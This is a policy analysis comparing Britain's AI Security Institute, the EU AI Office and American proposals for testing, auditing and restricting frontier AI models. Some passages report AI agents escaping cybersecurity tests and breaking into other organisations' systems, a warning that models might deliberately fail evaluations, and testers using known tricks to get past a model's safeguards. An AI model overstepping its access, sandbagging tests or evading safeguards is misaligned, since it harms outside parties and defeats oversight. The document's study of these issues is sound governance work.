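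IRIS was easy to abolish because Congress had never established it in law. The EPA's leaders controlled its staff and budget and could end the separation by reorganising their own agency. EFSA has stronger protection, since the EU could not abolish it without changing the General Food Law. But a law that preserved IRIS might not have preserved its influence. The chemicals office proposed dropping the formaldehyde figures in December 2025, two months before IRIS lost its place in the research office.

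## Britain's separate testing institute and the EU's combined AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, evaluates AI models and funds outside research, but it cannot approve a model or block its release. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, which both evaluates general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) and enforces the law on them. The EU therefore did not repeat for AI the division it made for food, where EFSA assesses risks and the Commission makes the decisions.

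Neither body approves models, because companies in Britain and the EU can release one without a permit. But the two can still be compared on how much a separate tester and a combined one can find out, and on whether anyone acts on the results.

### AISI's budget and legal position

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 its budget was £66 million a year, roughly what EFSA had in 2015 for all of its work on European food safety. It had more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million to award in grants, and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years of its existing budget.

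Ministers decide how much money AISI gets, and AISI decides which models to test and which outside projects to fund. It therefore both funds research and assesses risks, but it does not approve or refuse products.

AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its remit or close it without asking Parliament, much as the EPA's leaders did with IRIS. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for AISI to have a legal basis. Two years later, AISI still works through agreements with developers.

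Many of AISI's senior staff came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer previously led a team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have, between them, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These appointments give AISI expertise that few public bodies have, and a direct route to the head of government. They also create a risk of industry influence. The same risk led EFSA to exclude some well-qualified scientists from its panels.

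### How AISI tests a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on models likely to match or exceed the best ones available. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's February 2025 name change, describes several testing methods. In automated tests, a model answers large sets of questions and other language models grade the answers. In agent tests, the model receives software tools and a long task, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a protected computer system. Human experts also try to get dangerous help from the model, and some trials compare people who use the model with people who have only an internet search.

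AISI planned to combine these methods in three levels, with a worrying result at one level leading to the next.

| Level | What it involves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Custom work to draw out the model's abilities, with some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing and sometimes trials with people | Several weeks |

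If a developer hands over a model two weeks before release, AISI has time for little more than the light tests. The precision of the study therefore depends on the developer's timetable as well as AISI's budget, and a larger budget would not give AISI more time with the model.

Even the longest tests can miss something, because users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. AISI also warns that future models might deliberately fail a test. It concluded that the science was "too nascent" for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. That is a good reason not to issue safety certificates, but a weaker reason to go without the power to stop a release. A tester who watches a model break into a simulated hospital network has learned something definite about the danger, even though a model that fails to break in might still be dangerous.

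AISI also set out to decide in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold. Nobody got the FDA to do this before the American studies of BPA and mobile-phone radiation. However, AISI can only commit itself to an interpretation of the results, and cannot bind developers or ministers to any response.

### Losing and regaining access

For part of 2026 AISI could not test new American models before their release because the United States had blocked access for testers outside the country, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by October AISI had pre-release access again and was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government said the renewed access followed work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps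 up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The interruption shows that a decision in Washington can cut AISI's access from nearly all the important models to almost none, and neither money nor good relations with developers can fix this weakness. In the earlier worked example, a separate funder with better judgement than the approver still produced less welfare if it could study fewer than three quarters of the products. A British law compelling access would not fully solve the problem, because an American company could not obey it while American law forbade it to share the model.

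### What AISI's findings have led to

The clearest effect of AISI's tests has been on developers' safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Developers have good reason to make such fixes, because they protect the company's reputation and rarely prevent a launch.

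It is harder to show that AISI has delayed or restricted a release. AISI says its close work with companies lets it support their safety decisions, but it does not name a release that it changed. Restrictions that a developer chooses for itself are ambiguous evidence, because the developer's own tests and an outside tester's may well support the same decision. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a limited group in April 2026, but crediting AISI with that would require evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have released it more widely.

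AISI's most visible effect on the government came in late November, when its two directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

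On 30 November Burnham repeated the warning to a committee of MPs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a G20 agreement when Britain hosts the group in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but did not order them to accept it.

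The letter was not the only cause. A cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get his attention.

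AISI's work has changed some safeguards and helped change the government's priorities. There is much less evidence that it has changed a decision about whether to release a model.

### Whether AISI should become a regulator

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The main argument for leaving its powers unchanged is that developers share more with a partner than with a regulator. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models. A company might stop volunteering early versions or awkward internal results if AISI could use them to block a release or impose a fine.

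Critics reply that the arrangement cannot compel developers to act when it matters most. Smakman and Davies compared AI with medicines, financial services and climate policy in Britain and concluded that voluntary schemes cannot replace regulators with enforcement powers. They also argued that regulators and independent bodies should lead test design, because otherwise companies can shape the measures to suit themselves. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

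Both sides could be right about different kinds of information. A law can compel a company to hand over a finished model and existing documents, but it is much less useful for getting engineers to mention an odd result that nobody has written down. If AISI became a regulator, it would probably gain access to more models and documents but hear about fewer of these unwritten results.

The government has moved some way towards compulsion through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but accounts differ greatly on how far. Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, order them to run tests and punish refusal. The clause could cover a developer anywhere in the world if, say, a British energy company relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance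 protections against AI cyber threats* describes what appears to be the same amendment much more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would fill in the details through secondary legislation, which may explain some of the difference. The bill had not become law by early December.

Smith fears that new powers would make developers slower to offer their models in Britain, which has no comparable developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures provide a comparison that is usually missing when a regulator keeps a product out, because the models were on sale elsewhere. But Britain had no law requiring approval or testing of models, so its 7% must have other causes,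 such as data protection rules or commercial choices. The same causes probably account for part of the EU's 11%.

### A technical adviser, or a laboratory joined to the regulator

A compromise would keep AISI as a technical adviser and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. Smakman and Davies suggest something similar when they list AISI as part of the system that should support regulators. The regulator would compel developers to give access to their models, AISI would choose and pay for the tests, and the regulator would decide what to do about the results.

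This would come closer to fully separating research funding from approval than any of the arrangements for food, BPA, pesticides or industrial chemicals. Unlike EFSA, AISI already has a research budget and runs its own experiments. It would still need a statute to protect that budget, and the regulator would need a duty to respond publicly to its findings.

The compromise would only partly preserve developers' trust, because they would know that AISI's results could reach the regulator. The law could limit this by requiring AISI to pass on only results above a danger threshold it had published in advance. Developers could then discuss smaller problems with AISI in relative confidence. But a threshold set too high could leave the regulator unaware of a danger AISI had already seen.

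The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued in 2023 for joining research and regulation much more closely. It proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would test advanced models and serve as the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually an international one. It reasoned that researchers are still discovering new abilities in existing models, so nobody can write a fixed list of tests for inspectors, and regulators need to learn from the experiments as they happen. The laboratory would also have to decide which tests to keep secret, since a developer could train a model to pass the published ones.

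Sentinel would begin with voluntary cooperation from companies, but the institute thought governments could later require its evaluations for the most capable models they bought. The institute also wanted Sentinel to have far more money than AISI has. It cited DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year, 15 times AISI's £66 million, as a guide to the cost of working at the frontier.

This is a strong argument for close contact between researchers and regulators. The 1983 American committee made a similar one when it opposed moving risk assessment outside the agencies. But CLARITY-BPA showed that contact does not require a shared budget. The project lacked an agreement on how to use the results, and putting everyone in one laboratory would not have produced one.

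A joint laboratory would also have to choose between spending on research and spending on enforcement. In Stephenson's model, an agency in that position researches less than its overseers would like. The European Union's AI Office has to make this kind of choice.

### What the AI Office can do

Under the AI Act, companies can release a general-purpose model without getting approval first, but they must keep technical documentation. For the most capable models, they must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

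The Commission can now demand information from a company. If the answers are inadequate or it suspects a serious risk, it can obtain access to the model and evaluate it. It can order the company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

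These are considerable powers, but a model stays on the market unless the Commission uses them. Under approval regulation, it would stay off the market until officials approved it.

The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the unit can call on a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can also alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems.

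| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Outside help | Grants of over £15 million | Panel of 60 experts, and contractors |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By legal demand |
| Response to a dangerous result | Informs developers and ministers | Can order changes, restrict the model or fine the company |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on both AISI's advisory board and the EU's scientific panel. If AISI and the AI Office reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement will therefore be slightly weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that EFSA's agreement with national assessors was.

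### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. These were "simple" requests, the milder of the two kinds the law allows. The office also asked providers of the most capable models about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose law firm represents some of the providers, called the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

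The office then faced a harder case, a series of accidents during testing. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

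The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

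Some news reports, including Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), called this an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests for information come first and investigations are possible later. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

The act requires evaluation of very capable models, but the detailed commitment to outside testers comes from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. She told reporters that the act obliges companies to have outside experts test these models, a claim that also needs some qualification.

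The incidents raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so some lawyers think it does not. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office has little say over how the test is run but can act after the escape.

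Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. An official's answer in the article suggests that the Commission will be careful about doing so. AISI, which has no legal powers, may therefore see many models before the AI Office does, while a finding could still change the release.

The accidents also complicate the case for more research, because a badly contained test of an AI agent can itself harm other people. Virkkunen listed independent model evaluators as well as developers among those whose agents had escaped. A public funder that ordered more tests would have to pay for safer places to run them.

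### Whether either body does enough testing

AISI looks for the risks with the greatest potential for harm and does not weigh them against the benefits of a release. This is a research choice rather than a precautionary mandate, because AISI does not decide whether models are released. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation, but it does not specify how to balance these aims. Smakman and Davies warn that a second duty to promote innovation has weakened safety in other industries without much public benefit.

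A somewhat cautious AI Office should want more research. Companies release models by default, so a study is useful to the office when a bad result would lead it to step in. In the software example, where a safe model brings $100 million and a dangerous one does $400 million of harm, the weak study was no use to a cost-benefit regulator because even a bad result did not justify blocking the model.

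A regulator that weighted harm by 1.5 would block the model if the chance of danger exceeded 100/(100 + 600), or about 14%. It would leave the model on sale without a study or after a clean result, and block it after an alarm. It would value the weak study at $9 million, because blocking the model after an alarm avoids 0.06 × $600 million in weighted harm and gives up 0.27 × $100 million in benefits.

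Research Pessimism, which makes a cautious regulator neglect products it expects to refuse, is therefore a poor explanation for a small evaluation unit in Brussels. A more ordinary explanation is that the unit competes with the Commission's other work for money and staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

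Public staff numbers show that the AI Office is small, but not which useful tests it has failed to run. Virkkunen's admission that she learned of incidents from the press is better evidence of a gap. AISI's larger budget is also public, but comparing it with DeepMind's shows only that public testers have much less money than developers. It would be more informative if each body published how many frontier models reached the market before it had finished testing them, and whether the reason in each case was too little money, too little time or no access.

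## American proposals for a federal testing body and for auditors paid by developers

The United States has a public body that tests AI models much as Britain's AISI does, but with far less money. Most of the detailed bills in Congress would leave regular testing to private auditors that developers hire and pay. Several would also let an official or a judge stop a dangerous model, and a few would require government testing before release.

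### A small tester in a standards agency

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration later renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST has long experience of voluntary testing. For example, it ranks facial recognition programs that companies choose to submit. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) pointed to this example when it urged Congress to make the safety institute permanent.

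OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their major models before and after release. Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, and the institute published its evaluation of the model in November. The institute's researchers had used publicly known tricks to get past the model's safeguards and obtain answers it should have refused to give.

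CAISI still manages such agreements, tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law sets out these tasks, and neither the developers nor other agencies have to act on what CAISI finds.

Congress gives the US center for AI safety $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. Transformer puts the center's funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

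| | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's allocation from Congress | 10 |
| The same, with half of the loan | 15 |
| The most that a House committee could offer in June 2026 | 20 |
| The draft Great American AI Act | 100 |
| Britain's AISI | 80–90 |

CAISI has also had little influence on the government's main decisions about AI models. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department's export controls forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly told about the model's abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results seem to have mattered little.

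The administration has repeatedly intervened in CAISI's work. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Fall later resigned, and by November the head of NIST was acting director. By then the body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

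CAISSI has also moved closer to decision-makers. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while supporters expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money.

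Both expectations are plausible. CAISI's results went largely unused because it was separate from the decision over Anthropic's models, so reporting directly to the White House could make the tests more useful. But outsiders can no longer read the assessments, so they cannot tell whether a decision followed the evidence. The EPA's research office, by contrast, could publish a toxicity figure that the chemicals office later had to argue against.

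Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate AI policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that such appointments treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

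### Writing the center into law

In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give CAISI and its existing tasks a basis in law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding that amount.

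The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released the 269-page draft in June and then split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the relevant committee, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) puts the proposed funding at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The bill would only authorise this spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

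A statute would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, giving the centre some of the protection that EFSA has and the EPA's IRIS programme lacked. The statute alone would not stop the White House from choosing the director or withholding reports.

Lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning the public about an American company's product. The bill calls for a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST, and some members have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experts.

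Moving CAISI to the Energy Department could come close to funding separation. The Energy Department would choose and fund the tests, and the Commerce Department would decide what to do about the results, because another of Obernolte and Trahan's bills would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. The Great American AI Act would instead keep CAISI in the Commerce Department and have it license private auditors, so CAISI would supervise the industry as well as study it.

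### Bills that connect release to testing

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon appeared to retreat from this idea, promising that Trump would empower innovators and "not bureaucracy". The administration's executive order made early government access voluntary, so Hassett's idea has not become policy.

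Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The Energy Department would run the tests at public expense. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not set a pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules, possibly including licensing, to Congress.

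Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even one that a company uses only internally. It also describes Senator Mark Warner's framework, under which NIST would lead model testing and verification.

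Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private audits are not enough and wants compulsory government review. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, presents his plan as the main rival to the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review the largest developers and report certain kinds of imminent risk within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer.

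According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November independent safety tests and government authority to block models that officials judge unsafe. He also suggested a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. These proposals sound stricter than the company's draft bill, but much depends on whether the government would still have to go to court.

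Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to approval regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a charter to operate, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. A new authority, funded by charter fees, would manage the tests and oversee compliance. The proposal is only a framework so far and doesn't define "AI company".

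| Proposal | Who would pay for tests | Who would test | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Taxpayers | Energy Department | Nobody on the strength of the results, but skipping the tests would be illegal |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably developers | Developers and registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
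| National AI Charter Act | AI companies, through fees | The government | The government, by refusing approval |

None of these proposals gives one body an independent research budget and another the power to decide on approval. The Charter Act would largely combine the two roles, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would fund research without giving anyone the power to make a decision based on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an audit that found a serious danger short of an imminent catastrophe would not trigger the emergency power. The non-profit group Fathom (2026), which supports the Act, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

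The proposals may change considerably in the new Congress, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A bipartisan group of three House members also outlined a SAFE AI Act, separate from Warner's proposal of the same name. It would add outside checks, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). As of early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

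### The case against approval before release

Opponents of approval argue that delay also causes deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug of the type called beta blockers. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that the FDA is cautious because people blame it for the victims of a harmful drug but do not notice those whom a delayed drug would have saved.

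The essay then compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop and register a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often stays current. The comparison exaggerates the delay that approval would cause, because most of a drug's development time goes into discovery and trials. The FDA's review usually takes about a year or less.

In the earlier software example, testing first with the sharper study was worth $77 million, ignoring delay, compared with $50 million for immediate release. If the model has a commercial life of 12 months and the test takes one month, testing first is still worth about $71 million. Immediate release becomes the better choice only if the test takes more than about four months. Britain's AISI planned for its most thorough tests to take several weeks, so a well-run approver could stay within that limit, though one with a backlog like those at EFSA or the EPA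 could not.

Regulators could also have options besides approving or rejecting a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate" at which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a model could be released. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing its release.

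Another objection is that large companies can survive legal costs and delays that would ruin a small competitor. Most of the American proposals try to avoid this with size thresholds. Baker Botts reports that the framework behind Anthropic's bill, for example, would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a smaller company might build a dangerous model cheaply, especially if it can learn from models others have published.

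The essay also argues that requiring approval could violate the constitutional right to free speech, because AI models produce speech and the government would restrain it in advance. A rule limited to dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, should be easier to defend than one that also examined political content, as China's does. But a court could still object to banning a whole model if only some of its output is dangerous.

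As an alternative, the essay recommends voluntary testing, technical standards and a rapid response to specific threats. CAISI had skilled staff and agreements with the leading developers, but nobody had to act on its results, which is a good reason to doubt that voluntary testing is enough. The essay's point about blame is harder to answer, because an approver with more evidence from a separate research body would still face more criticism for permitting a harmful model than for delaying a useful one.

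### Auditors whom the developer hires

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor would check each year whether they had followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan was good enough. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, this second requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years.

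The second kind of audit is more valuable, because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly, but finding enough qualified people to do it is harder. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether there were enough auditors and whether they were independent. Fathom expects competition between auditors to improve their methods, and notes that the government could revoke the licence of an auditor that does poor work. Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill still lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

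The idea of licensed private auditors owes much to Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposed that the government authorise several competing private bodies, each with its own standards. Developers who chose to join one would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom at the time, so his support and Fathom's shouldn't count as two independent endorsements.

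California's SB 813 applied much the same idea in its original 2025 version. The state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. These auditors could not prevent a release, but a certified developer could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over injury or damage. This has the same weakness as the Supreme Court's decision on glyphosate labels, because the certificate could protect the developer even if the auditor had overlooked the danger that caused the harm.

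Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state and meet rules on independence, and would let people report auditors' misconduct to a state agency. The bill would not require developers to commission audits, but its rules could still help if another law did, for example by making it harder for an auditor to take a job with a company it had just assessed.

Illinois has taken the more direct route of requiring audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) described bills in Illinois and New York that would require developers to publish safety plans and undergo an outside audit each year. Illinois's SB 315, which belongs to this group, lets developers hire their own auditors and does not make a model's release depend on a favourable report.

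The California report also recommended legal protection for outside researchers who test models without an invitation. Developers don't choose or pay these researchers, so they are more independent than any of the auditors in these bills. But they usually see only the released model, and they lack the access a hired auditor can negotiate.

Developers have offered some outsiders much more access. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's November proposals would make this compulsory and give the evaluators "employee-like access", so they could study a model during development and hear about problems that nobody had put in a report. But the Associated Press points out that under the voluntary arrangements,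 a company can limit what evaluators see or end the relationship.

The White House accord of September, under which six technology companies are to hire external auditors, also relies on the companies' cooperation. In November the administration had still not explained how it would check that they kept their promises.

| Auditor | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Legal effect of a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
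| FRONTIER Act verifier | Developer, among licensed bodies | Developer | May support an emergency order |
| SB 813 certifier | Developer, among designated bodies | Developer | The developer does not gain the extra defence in court |
| Auditor under AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | Usually the company audited | None under this bill |
| Auditor under SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Does not block release |
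| Embedded evaluator | Developer | Depends on the agreement | None |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Developer | Developer | None |

In nearly every case, the developer can reward a favourable auditor with more work. To counter this, a licensing system would have to make hiding a serious problem cost the auditor more, on average, than reporting it. Suppose an auditor expects $30 million in future fees from a developer but would lose them if it reported a serious problem. If it hides the problem and the government finds out, it will lose a licence worth $100 million in all. Considering only the money, the auditor does better by reporting the problem if the chance of discovery is above 30%.

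If the same developer provided most of the auditor's business, and the licence was worth only $40 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 75% to favour an honest report. Very few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, so many verifiers could be in this position. If the fee and future contracts did not depend on the developer, the auditor would gain no money by hiding the problem, and even a small chance of discovery would be enough.

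### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a similar change on real auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution every year and send the results to the regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

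The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed the rules in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
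- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the back-checks.

In the control group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which would be very unlikely if they had reported what they measured.

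Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the factories covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not come from the new system attracting more honest people.

Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts. The state's regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, so an honest report could be expensive for a factory that did not cut its pollution. The regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

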